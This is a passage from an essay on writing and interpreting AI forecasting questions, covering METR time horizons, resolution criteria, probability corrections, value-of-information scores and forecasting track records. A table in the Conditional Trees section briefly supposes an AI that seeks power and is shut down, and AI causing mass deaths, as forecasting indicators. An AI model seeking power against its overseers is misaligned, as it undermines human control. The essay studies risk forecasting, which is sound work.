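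The revision also affected other forecasts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists the switch to version 1.1 first among its reasons for expecting an Automated Coder sooner. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models and the impressive performance of Claude Opus 4.6 also contributed. The authors don't say how much each reason mattered, so readers can't tell how far the forecasts would have moved if METR had kept its old tasks.

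METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described version 1.1 as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all the tasks. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, and the November update by Kinniment and colleagues changed the tasks again.

A question about "METR's time horizon at the end of 2026" could therefore mean at least three things:

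- **The figure METR publishes, on whatever tasks it uses by then.** The answer is easy to look up, but forecasters also have to predict which tasks METR will choose.
- **The horizon on version 1.1.** This is what people had in front of them when they forecast in the spring, but the best models may be beyond what those tasks can measure.
- **The length of software task that AI can really do.** This is closest to what most readers want to know, and somebody would have to estimate it.

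An AI system's true capability and its measured capability can differ a lot. In March, Cotra guessed that the true 50% time horizon on software tasks like METR's would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, but doubted that METR could build enough tasks to measure it.

No single factor would convert old thresholds into new ones, because when METR tested the same models on both versions of the suite, the changes in their time horizons ranged from −57% to +55%. When a suite gains longer tasks, Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading the horizons alongside plots that show whether the time a task takes humans still predicts how difficult it is for AI.

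Timing can also cause disputes. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and may publish much later, so a model released in December 2026 might not have a published horizon until 2027. The criteria should specify whether the model's release date or METR's publication date counts.

METR may still have been right to change its tasks. Newsroom America cites the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the move toward more creative evaluations. Adding open-ended tasks probably makes the measure a better guide to real research, but it also makes old forecasts harder to score.

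### Contests and benchmarks that end

Sometimes a measure disappears before the question resolves. The weaker Metaculus AGI question remained usable after the Loebner contest ended because it requires only a Turing test of the same type. But the contest also supplied judges and a procedure, and without them resolution depends more on the developer's statement and the three-person vote.

FRI's question about LiveCodeBench Pro runs to the end of 2030, and few benchmarks stay useful that long. Once the best models solve nearly every problem, companies stop reporting scores and the maintainers have little reason to continue.

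Question writers often prepare for this with a fallback clause, which says that the last value under the old method counts if the publisher stops publishing or changes its method. This removes the ambiguity but can produce a badly misleading answer. For example, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026, measured on version 1.1. If a fallback clause had fixed that value as the answer for the end of 2026, the answer would have left out more than seven months of progress, and the experts' median of 3.4 hours would have looked almost perfect.

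For questions about dates, a platform can instead score the part of the forecast that it can check. Let *T* be the date of the event and *L* the last date on which anyone could confirm that it hadn't happened. For any later date *t*,

P(*T* = *t*) = P(*T* > *L*) × P(*T* = *t*, given that *T* > *L*).

The last factor can't exceed 1, so under the logarithmic rule no final score can exceed ln P(*T* > *L*). Suppose METR stopped measuring at the end of 2027 and no model had reached an 80% horizon of eight hours. A forecaster who had put 70% on later dates could score at most −0.36, and one who had put 20% on them, at most −1.61. The platform could award these maximum scores, which would reward the first forecaster for expecting a later date but wouldn't measure how well either had predicted how much later.

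### The letter of a question and its intent

When the wording and the purpose of a question point to different answers, someone has to choose between them. Tradesports set aside the literal wording in its ruling on Yasser Arafat but followed it on the missile contract.

Strict reading lets forecasters rely on the wording they saw when they made their forecasts. Reading by intent better serves the person who asked, who wanted to know about the event rather than the wording, but it means forecasters must also predict the resolver's judgment. Suppose a question asked whether the US government would nationalize an AI lab, and the government nationalized Ford. If forecasters thought there was a 60% chance that administrators would count Ford as an AI lab, the forecast would be about 60%, even though everybody knew what had happened.

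The blog post *Systematizing Epistemics* compares ways of resolving forecasts to accounting. American accounting relies on detailed rules written in advance, while international accounting relies more on principles, and people work out the details as cases arise. The post argues that question writers usually adopt the first approach without considering the second.

In a discussion of the post, its author gave the example of a question on whether the Senate would pass a particular gun bill, H.R. 2280, with 51 votes. The wording is clear, but the question would resolve no if Congress put the same measures into another bill or passed a Republican's version instead. Asking about "a bill such as H.R.2280" would cover those cases, but someone would then have to decide how similar the other bill must be.

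The author thinks intent should decide how a question resolves only when the wording is ambiguous. A reader objected that people disagree about what is clear. One question had seemed unambiguous to that reader and to its writer, but it confused another forecaster. The reader also thought that flexible rulings work only in small, like-minded groups, and trusted Polymarket less after it had, in the reader's opinion, changed the criteria of a market on a US election.

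The author's rule is reasonable, and the reader's objection matters less if the question writer states the intent before forecasting starts. Forecasters can then take it into account, and the resolver doesn't have to rely on memory alone. When the wording is clear but doesn't match the intent, a platform could score the question as worded and record separately whether the intended event happened. That would keep the scores fair and help anyone who studies the record later, but it would come too late for someone who had already acted on the forecast.

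### Checks on the resolver and the measure

- Who decides, and will they still be available and willing on the resolution date?
- Does the resolver gain or lose from either answer?
- If a panel decides, did forecasters give a probability or a share of votes?
- Which version of the measure counts, and does it still work at the level the question asks about?
- Has the publisher revised its past figures, and would the revision have changed the answer?
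- What happens if the publisher stops, or never tests the best model?
- Did the writer state the intent, and how has this resolver ruled when wording and intent conflicted?

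## When an aggregate forecast can inform a decision

A planner needs the probability of the construct the question is meant to measure, but a forecast gives only the probability that the question resolves "yes", even if the resolver is fair and the measure is stable. Two further estimates are enough to derive the construct's probability from the forecast, though both are usually rough guesses.

### Correcting a probability

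Let *E* be the event the planner cares about and *Y* a "yes" on the question, both by the same date. Let *s* be P(*Y* | *E*), the chance of a "yes" if the event happens, and *f* be P(*Y* | not *E*), the chance of a "yes" if it doesn't. Dafoe's two conditions amount to an *s* near 1 and an *f* near 0. A "yes" can come with the event or without it, so

P(*Y*) = *s* × P(*E*) + *f* × (1 − P(*E*)).

Solving for P(*E*) gives

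P(*E*) = (P(*Y*) − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Suppose the forecast is 60% and *s* is 0.9. If *f* is 0.1, the probability of the event is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. If *f* is 0.5, the probability is 0.1/0.4, or 25%.

Suppose a ministry can spend $30 million on preparations that would save it $100 million if the event happens. Preparing is worth the money if the event is more than 30% likely. The ministry should prepare if *f* is 0.1 but not if *f* is 0.5, even though the forecast is 60% in both cases. The choice changes when *f* reaches about 0.47.

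A ministry that can't decide between the two values of *f* can still act. If both seem equally plausible, the average probability is about 44%, so it should prepare. It also loses less on average by preparing when the event is 25% likely ($5 million) than by failing to prepare when it is 62.5% likely ($32.5 million).

The formula has several limits:

- **It needs *s* to be well above *f*.** A one-point change in the forecast moves P(*E*) by 1/(*s* − *f*) points, which is 1.25 points in the first case and 2.5 in the second. If *s* and *f* are equal, the forecast contains no information about the event.
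- **The forecast has to lie between *f* and *s*.** With a 60% forecast and an *f* of 0.65, the formula gives a negative probability. The planner thinks a "yes" is at least 65% likely whatever happens, so they disagree with the crowd about the question itself and have to settle that first.
- **It can correct the same gap twice.** If many forecasters answered the headline and ignored the criteria, the 60% is already partly a forecast of the event.
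- **The estimates apply to one deadline.** A later deadline gives more time for a false "yes", so *f* for 2035 is usually higher than *f* for 2028.

### Correcting a date

When a forecast is about dates, the planner has to estimate the lag between the proxy and the construct. Suppose a crowd gives the proxy a 30% chance of occurring by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2030, 55% by the end of 2031 and 65% by the end of 2033. The planner thinks the construct is equally likely to arrive at the same time as the proxy, two years later or five years later.

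For the construct to arrive by the end of 2030, the proxy must arrive by 2030, 2028 or 2025, depending on whether the lag is zero, two or five years. The crowd's probabilities for those dates are 50%, 30% and zero, which average 27%. The same calculation for the end of 2033 gives 50%, so the median date is 2033 for the construct, compared with 2030 for the proxy. A planner who acts only if the probability of arrival by 2030 is above 30% would therefore no longer act.

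This assumes the lag doesn't depend on when the proxy arrives, which may be wrong. If AI passes the test early because progress is very fast, it may also gain the missing abilities quickly. If the lag is never more than two years when the proxy arrives by the end of 2028, the chance that the construct arrives by the end of 2030 is about 37%, back above the threshold. The lag can also be negative, as when AI has an ability for years before anybody runs the test.

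### How much a question's answer would teach

A planner can use *s* and *f* to work out how much they would learn when the question resolves. In the first case above, a "yes" would raise the probability of the event from 62.5% to 94%, and a "no" would lower it to 16%. In the second, a "yes" would raise it only from 25% to 37.5%, and a "no" would lower it to 6%.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, an FRI study, turned this idea into a score for forecasting questions. They call the score value of information. For an indicator question *C* and an ultimate question *U*, it is

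VOI = P(*C*) × KL(P(*U* | *C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × KL(P(*U* | not *C*), P(*U*)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability *p* is from an old one *q*:

KL(*p*, *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

The result is the average improvement in a forecaster's logarithmic score on *U* from learning the answer to *C*. McCaslin and colleagues divide it by the largest possible improvement, which comes from learning the answer to *U* itself. A score of 100% means that the indicator would determine the answer to *U*, and 0% means that it would not change the forecast. In the ministry's two cases, the scores are about 53% and 13%.

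The study's ultimate question was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the population below 5,000. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person for events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change that person's estimate of the risk, usually at three successive dates. The interviews led to 75 questions. Eight superforecasters screened these, spending about a minute on each. The researchers then surveyed superforecasters and 11 experts about a smaller set in more depth.

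| Event | Superforecasters' score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and a panel sees no effective response | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of banking, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI by 2050 because it seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
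| AI investment is high in 2070, but safety is difficult and neglected | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI by 2070 is both generally capable and, on the available evidence, aligned with human intentions | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Machines match human intelligence before 2040 (from Metaculus) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

An unlikely event can score highly. One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and the chance of AI systems shutting many people out of services at 0.5%. If that happened, the superforecaster would raise the extinction estimate to 10%. The event therefore accounts for half of the total risk (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%), and it scored 25%.

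That one answer also accounts for most of the group's result, because the other seven superforecasters averaged only about 0.5% on the same question. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. The screening was also weak, since a question the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half ranked second among the experts' questions for 2030.

McCaslin and colleagues compared their interview-based questions with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. The superforecasters rated nine of the 13 interview-based questions above all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview-based ones were nine times as informative on average (*p* = .025). Among those resolving later, they were 11 times as informative, but that result could more easily be due to chance (*p* = .10). Popular questions about chess and AI-made films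 scored 0.00%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the platforms, whose users didn't write their questions to learn about extinction. The ratings also came only from superforecasters, who put the risk at 0.25% on average. The experts, who put it at about 17% on average, gave the Metaculus question on human-level machines their third-highest score. Someone who believes that very capable AI is dangerous learns more from a question about capability than someone who doesn't.

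The same answer can make some people more worried and others less. The experts became more worried on average if no capable, aligned AI existed by 2070, but the superforecasters became less worried, perhaps because they took it to mean that very capable AI would not exist at all.

Value of information measures changes in belief, which may not affect a decision. If a ministry's estimate would rise from 70% to 95% after a "yes" and fall to 40% after a "no", the ministry would learn a lot, but its decision wouldn't change if it would prepare at 40% anyway. The score also doesn't account for when the answer arrives. The superforecasters' top question would be very informative, but it would resolve "yes" only after AI had killed a million people, and governments would presumably want to act before then.

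### Accurate forecasts and valid questions

A forecast's accuracy is separate from the quality of the proxy it predicts. AI forecasts have often been inaccurate, mostly because they predicted too little progress. In September 2025 FRI reported that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts.

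Earlier forecasters made similar mistakes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest organized by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which professional forecasters predicted that the best MATH score would be 12.7% by June 2022. Many thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely, but progress was much faster than they expected. Forecasters underestimated progress again in Steinhardt's contest for 2023. Steinhardt's own predictions did better, with the MATH result at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th.

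The errors have continued. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups, including his own:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
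| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | Apparently September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None yet (most forecasters) | None yet |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

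Even this record depends on how people measure the outcomes. Todd puts the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2025 at 53%, while FRI puts it at 33%. The two sources may have used different sets of problems, but both scores are far higher than LEAP's experts expected for 2026.

Forecasters' success on other subjects hasn't carried over to AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Yet both they and the top human forecasters have kept underestimating AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous math problems, by the end of the year. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September.

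Forecasting tournaments also differ from most planning. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), their questions have clear-cut limits that real situations lack.

### What the errors imply for the construct

Whether the other things people care about will also come sooner than forecast depends on why the forecasters were wrong.

If a planner raises the forecast from 60% to 75% to allow for past underestimates, the probability of the construct rises from 62.5% to 81%, given an *s* of 0.9 and an *f* of 0.1. But the forecasters may have been too slow because developers found it easier than expected to train AI for this kind of test, which would also make a false "yes" more likely. If *f* rises to 0.5, the correction raises only the probability of the proxy, and the probability of the construct stays at 62.5%.

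In mathematics, the surprise extended beyond benchmark scores to the ability they were meant to measure. Todd had expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and finding something new. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems, so the benchmark results had been a sign of real mathematical ability.

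The economy has been different so far, since scores rose much faster than expected while GDP and employment hardly moved. Revenue falls between the two. It exceeded forecasts, and a company can't raise it just by training on a test, so customers evidently found the systems more useful than forecasters had expected. But revenue can be high even if the effects on the wider economy are small.

A planner should also avoid counting one error many times. Todd attributes many of his misses to a single uncertainty, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected for this at the end of 2025. Anyone who now adds several years' worth of correction to a forecast may be adjusting for a mistake that the forecasters have already fixed.

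### Tests for a decision-maker

**Does the choice change within the plausible range of *s* and *f*?** The table shows the probability of the construct when the forecast is 60%.

| | *f* = 0.1 | *f* = 0.3 | *f* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0.95 | 59% | 46% | 22% |
| *s* = 0.9 | 62.5% | 50% | 25% |
| *s* = 0.7 | 83% | 75% | 50% |

A ministry that acts when the probability is above 30% can rely on the forecast if it is confident that *f* is no more than 0.3, because every value in the first two columns is above that threshold. If *f* could be 0.5, it needs to study the criteria before it acts. A lower *s* raises the estimate, because the event also happens in some of the cases that resolve "no".

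**Do differently worded questions lead to the same choice?** Forecasts can differ and still support the same decision. The dates from the AI Futures Project, Metaculus and LEAP are 2027, 2030 and 2050. A government deciding whether to write an emergency plan over the next six months would reach the same answer with any of them. But a ten-year research program would finish too late for the first two dates and comfortably early for the third, so a funder considering one has to decide which question fits its purpose.

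**Is the trend more informative than the level?** Sarma and colleagues consider the shift toward earlier dates robust because it appears across several methods and definitions, but they consider the dates themselves very sensitive to wording. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the forecast dates for two milestones moved earlier, by 13 years for machines doing every task and by 48 years for full automation of labor, so a planner couldn't have used one shift to predict the size of the other.

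A constant bias partly cancels out in changes between forecasts. If *s* and *f* stay the same and the forecast rises by 10 points, the probability of the construct rises by 10/(*s* − *f*) points. But if *s* or *f* drifts, the forecast can rise while the probability of the construct falls. Suppose a forecast rises from 60% to 70% while companies start to target the test, raising *f* from 0.1 to 0.4. With *s* at 0.9, the probability of the construct falls from 62.5% to 60%.

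The warning has to come early enough for the decision-maker to act. A regulator that needs two years to hire inspectors can't wait for a proxy event that usually happens only one year before the outcome it stands for. It has to either act on the forecast while a "yes" is still uncertain or find an earlier proxy.

Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reassessing a plan, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks without help, or AI systems automating more than half of AI research. They also warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. Triggers like these have the same validity problems as forecasting questions. Where *f* is 0.5, as in the ministry's second case, the construct would be only 37.5% likely even after the trigger had been met. That probability justifies reassessing the plan, but not assuming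 that the event has happened.

### Decisions that suit aggregates, and decisions that don't

Aggregates work well for preparations that need few resources and can be reversed. If drafting a contingency plan is worthwhile at a 5% risk, a 60% forecast supports drafting it for every combination in the table above. Aggregates are also useful when the proxy is almost the same as the construct. An exam board that wants to know whether students can get AI to answer its questions should care about a forecast of AI exam scores, even if those scores are a poor measure of general intelligence.

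Aggregate forecasts work poorly for expensive, irreversible choices that depend on exact timing, such as closing a training college because its graduates' jobs are forecast to disappear in 2031. Other decisions can be made almost without them. Sarma and colleagues think investment in innovation should continue whatever people believe about timelines, and that workforce policy can respond to job losses as they appear. Waiting to respond is reasonable only if help can reach workers about as fast as they lose their jobs.

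An ordinary aggregate is also little help in choosing between policies. Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker can't tell from a 20% chance of an event whether a particular action would make it less likely. They recommend conditional questions, in which forecasters estimate the probability of an outcome if a government adopts a given policy.

Conditional forecasts can mislead too. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. The answer may be yes because an already weak economy helps them win, even if their victory doesn't harm the economy. Likewise, serious AI accidents may be more likely in futures where a government passes a strict AI law, because earlier accidents persuaded it to act.

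Forecasters could reduce this problem by holding other causes fixed. Ten yes-or-no causes have up to 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people to forecast but feasible for AI forecasters. Nobody yet knows how well this approach works. About a year before Alexander's article, FRI found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. People also find conditional questions hard, and many superforecasters in the conditional-trees study at first gave answers that contradicted each other.

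FRI is now testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which is impossible with a real economy.

### Separating the arrival of AI from its effects

A forecast of AI's economic effects combines a forecast of how capable AI will be with a forecast of what would follow from that capability. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Chicago Fed working paper by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), separates the two. Its respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Each gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and then forecast the American economy in each case.

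| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Economists' median GDP growth forecast, 2025–2029 | 2.0% a year | 2.6% a year | 3.3% a year |

Weighting the growth forecasts by the probabilities gives about 2.5%, the same as the economists' overall median. A planner who disagrees about the pace of AI progress can change the probabilities and keep the economists' growth forecast for each scenario. With a 50% chance of rapid progress, 40% of moderate and 10% of slow, the result is 2.9%. This is approximate because medians don't combine exactly. Still, it suggests that even a much more bullish view of AI would raise these economists' near-term growth forecast by less than half a percentage point.

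Karger and colleagues also combined the slow and moderate scenarios and split the variance in the economists' 2030 growth forecasts into four sources. Individual economists' own uncertainty about growth within a scenario accounted for 78.7% of the variance. Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about the probability of rapid progress accounted for 0.3%.

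Knowing for certain whether AI progress would be rapid would remove, on average, only about 5% of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts. If they learned that it would be rapid, they would become less certain about growth, and the standard deviation would rise from 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points. Better forecasts of AI capability would be less useful to a finance ministry than better evidence on how quickly businesses can put AI to use.

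The separation isn't perfect because each scenario covers both mental and physical work, so two economists who consider "rapid" progress may imagine quite different robots. Some of their apparent disagreement about economics could then be disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because the written explanations described fairly similar kinds of AI. They also acknowledge that showing people historical growth figures may have anchored the answers.

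The result also depends on which outcome is being forecast. The economists expected rapid progress to matter more for work over the longer term than the 2030 growth figures suggest. Their median forecast for the share of adults in the labor force in 2050 was 55% under rapid progress and 59.2% under slow progress. The share was 62% in early 2026. For a safety researcher worried about losing control of AI, the probability of that outcome might depend heavily on which scenario comes true.

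### Is a flawed aggregate better than none?

A good argument for using aggregates despite these problems is that the usual alternative is the opinion of an adviser or a company leader who gives no number and is never scored. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to estimate the risk of biological catastrophes in a cost-benefit analysis. It treats them as its "gold standard" but acknowledges that they could be wrong. Participants had typically spent dozens of hours on their forecasts and had incentives to do them well.

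Written forecasts also make it possible to learn from mistakes. Because superforecasters gave numbers, we know that they underestimated AI performance on FrontierMath and AI companies' revenue. An adviser who said in 2024 that AI would "keep improving steadily" can claim to have been right whatever happened.

However, a scored answer to the wrong question can be worse than an unscored answer to the right one. People tend to stop discussing a question once they have a precise figure, and officials who quote "60%" may never ask what would count as a "yes". The tournament's superforecasters and experts also disagreed substantially about biological risks, so a planner who used only one group's number would hide much of the uncertainty.

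Both arguments are right, but they support different uses. An aggregate is a better starting point than an adviser's impression if the planner states *s* and *f* and shows how the choice depends on them. Those two numbers will often be unscored opinion, so the correction still relies on judgment. But it lets colleagues argue about something specific, such as whether a false "yes" is closer to 10% or 50% likely, which they can investigate by reading the criteria. If they can't narrow the range enough to settle the choice, the planner should look for a better question or choose preparations that make sense either way.

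## How to write a question that stays close to its purpose

A planner who can't find a good enough question can write one or ask a forecasting site to write it. The writer can close any gap between the question's wording and its purpose while it is still a draft, whereas someone reading the finished forecast can only guess how large the gap is. Writing the question takes seven steps, and each depends on earlier choices.

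### Step 1: start from the decision

The writer should note who will use the forecast, what they might do differently because of it, and the last date they could change their decision. If a ministry has to decide on a retraining program in 2028, a question that resolves in 2035 can give it a forecast but not an outcome in time, so the writer should add a question that resolves before then.

It also helps to find out what the users disagree about. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, did this for the future relationship between the US Department of Defense and Silicon Valley. It interviewed and surveyed 17 experts and policymakers, separated those who expected the relationship to improve from those who didn't, and looked for specific forecasts on which the two groups differed. They differed most clearly on Americans' confidence in the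 military, big technology companies' revenue and the value of those companies' defense contracts. Questions on these subjects are worth asking because the answers should change some users' minds.

Another disagreement was harder to turn into a question. Nearly half of the optimists thought a stronger tech sector would improve the relationship, and none of the others did, so the two groups could agree on every revenue forecast and still draw opposite conclusions about it. Epoch AI describes a similar problem with AI benchmarks. Two people may expect the same scores, but one expects human-level AI much later because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

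FRI gets question ideas from its LEAP panel. It asked panelists to list AI's cognitive limitations in their own words, then turned the most common answers into a forecasting question for the next wave. This brings in subjects the writers might have missed, though the most common answer isn't always the most informative. FRI's interviews for the conditional-trees study also changed which subjects came up. McCaslin and colleagues classed 20% of the resulting questions as being about harm from AI, compared with 7% of questions on existing platforms.

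### Step 2: choose proxies that fail in different ways

The closer a question is to what people care about, the harder it usually is to settle. Parallel Forecast, the project behind the guide to question writing, illustrated this with AI "take-off", the transition to very powerful AI. Whether take-off will be slow is an important question, but a vague one. A clear question is whether world output will double within four years before it first doubles within one year, but that may take decades to resolve. A question that resolves quickly is whether someone will match the best StarCraft II program by the end of 2020 with under $10,000 of computing, but it has little to do with take-off.

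Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, calls this the trade-off between rigor and relevance. To address it, he proposes the question cluster, a set of small questions that each bear a little on a large one. A cluster on whether China will become more aggressive might cover clashes around disputed islands, fishing rights and defense spending. Margaret Levi, who attended the class, objected that each incident might have its own local cause, so together they wouldn't amount to greater aggression. Tetlock accepted this but thought a cluster could still shift a debate toward one side.

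How much agreement among several proxies should change a planner's estimate depends on whether the proxies share a weakness. Suppose a planner starts at 50%, and each of three proxies has an 80% chance of resolving "yes" if the construct is present and a 20% chance if it isn't. One "yes" multiplies the odds by four. If the proxies fail independently, three "yes" results raise the probability to 64/65, or about 98%. If they always fail together, the second and third results add nothing, and the probability stays at 80%. Three coding benchmarks would be close to always failing together.

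Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend indicators that correlate strongly with the outcome and weakly with each other. They had no objective way to check whether experts were choosing good ones by hunch, so they proposed an evidence ratio. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

|mean P(*X* | *A*) − mean P(*X* | not *A*)| / average standard deviation,

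where *A* is the indicator, *X* is a later event, and the standard deviation measures how much forecasters disagree about *X* once they assume an answer to *A*. In their illustration, forecasters give explosive economic growth by 2045 a 45% chance if AI does well on a programming benchmark by 2030, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 10 points in each case, the ratio would be 3.5. For whether the Red Sox win the World Series, it would be about zero. The ratio still depends on opinion, since a high value shows only that forecasters agree the indicator matters.

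There is evidence that different proxies for AI progress err in different directions. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analyzed 69 resolved questions and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. A planner who followed only the benchmarks would have thought AI in general was ahead of expectations. However, a proxy also has to be relevant. One of the computing measures was the power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations rather than AI.

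CSET tried clusters on a larger scale on its forecasting site, Foretell. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, wrote three scenarios for 2025, listed trends that would lead to each, and chose published figures to represent the trends. They then compared the crowd's forecast for each figure with a projection from past data:

trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection) / size of the projection's 95% confidence interval.

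For trade between the US and China in 2021, the crowd's forecast was $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that by the interval of $156 billion gave a departure of 0.9 toward greater tension. The other three measures of tension scored 1.1, 0.5 and 0, so the average of all four was 0.6. Giving trade half the weight and the measure that scored 0 a tenth raised the average to 0.8.

Page and colleagues did not average the trends into a score for each scenario, because they thought this would magnify any errors in choosing and weighting the measures. Their figures support that decision. They read the forecasts as favoring the two scenarios with rising tension, but a simple average would have put the third scenario first, largely because one of its trends, remote work, relied on a single measure with a departure of 5.2.

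From early results on 16 resolved questions, CSET thought the crowd might be good at spotting departures from trend. Those results tested the forecasters, but to test the clusters, someone would also have to judge which scenario the world of 2025 most resembled. In January 2022, according to CSET, Foretell became part of a larger program to support US government decisions.

Good Judgment, a company Tetlock co-founded, sells clusters of related forecasting questions to businesses. In Luckbox's *Combining related forecasting questions into clusters can reveal bigger-picture insights*, Good Judgment's chief executive recommends covering a subject from political, economic, financial and other perspectives, and claims that combining the probabilities gives a comprehensive forecast. The article's evidence is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. That figure measures accuracy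 on individual questions, so it doesn't show that the clusters answered the larger questions.

### Step 3: state the intent and define the terms

A sentence or two explaining the question's purpose can prevent misreadings. Tetlock describes a forecasting question on whether French or Swiss medical teams would find evidence of polonium in Yasser Arafat's remains. Some forecasters thought it was about whether Israel had killed Arafat, and answered no. The teams did find evidence of polonium. The best forecasters had given a higher probability because they considered several ways the polonium could have got there. The question's writer could have added that it was about the teams' findings, not who was responsible.

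Parallel Forecast tried to standardize definitions so that question writers wouldn't have to define terms from scratch. Its *Dictionary v0.3.0* gives examples and non-examples for many of its terms. Under its definition, a job is "automatable" if a machine can outperform the median employee, with up to six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times the employee's cost. As of 2019, the jobs of ambulance driver and epidemiologist didn't meet this definition. Writers can cite a version number, so forecasters know which definition applies even if the dictionary changes later.

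A shared definition can be wrong for a particular purpose. The cost limit suits a question about what is technically possible, but a labor ministry needs a much lower one. The dictionary also takes its list of jobs from US labor statistics, which had no category for machine learning in 2019, so it excludes machine learning developers. A question about automating jobs would leave out the people AI strategists most want to know about. Parallel was seeking a usable standard for forecasting, not a consensus among AI researchers. The published version is still 0.3.0, the same as at the 2019 launch.

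### Step 4: set the thresholds

A good threshold is one where the answer is uncertain and would change the decision. A yes-or-no answer provides an average of one bit of information when the probability of yes is 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.14 bits at 2%. The writer can ask a few forecasters for their 10th, 50th and 90th percentile estimates, then choose several thresholds within that range. If the decision depends on a value outside the range, the writer should also include that value.

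Some constructs need several alternative thresholds. FRI's question on AI systems shutting people out of services resolves yes if, in any country, AI systems freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year, keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election, or do one of several other things. Listing alternatives reduces false noes, because the same kind of harm can arise in different ways, but it also creates more ways to get a false yes. For instance, a badly designed banking system could freeze assets on that scale without AI having gained any general power over people.

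### Step 5: name the resolver and a fallback

In 2019 Parallel Forecast released a free database of 76 questions about AI, each with detailed resolution criteria. One was whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a high-school mathematics exam by 2021. It would resolve yes in any of three cases:

1. A credible report showed a model scoring at least 70% on the tasks in a 2019 DeepMind paper.
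2. A council of experts judged it 95% likely that a competent lab could build such a model if it tried.
3. A model did something on another benchmark that the council judged, with 95% confidence, to be equally impressive.

The second clause covers abilities that nobody bothers to demonstrate. Parallel Forecast gave the example of someone predicting in 2000 that by 2020 a program would learn to play Othello at a superhuman level just by playing against itself. The methods behind DeepMind's AlphaZero could very plausibly have produced such a program, but nobody built a powerful Othello program that way. The third clause covers researchers moving on to a different benchmark.

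The 95% bar makes the question less likely to wrongly resolve yes under those two clauses, but it can still wrongly resolve no. If the experts think it 80% likely that a lab could build the model, the question resolves no, even though a lab could build it in four out of five such cases if the experts are well calibrated. None of the clauses helps if a model scores well only because its developers tailored it to the benchmark, and the writers admitted they had no good solution to that.

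Parallel Forecast also set up the expert council, a group of AI researchers who volunteered to judge questions for any forecasting project, with a public record of their verdicts. Several of the database's questions had forecasts on Metaculus' separate AI site. Of the questions that site ran in late 2019 and early 2020, 34 had resolved by mid-2023, and Prieto found no sign of bias in the forecasts. This is mildly encouraging about the forecasters, but it doesn't show whether a three-way clause gives better answers than a benchmark score alone.

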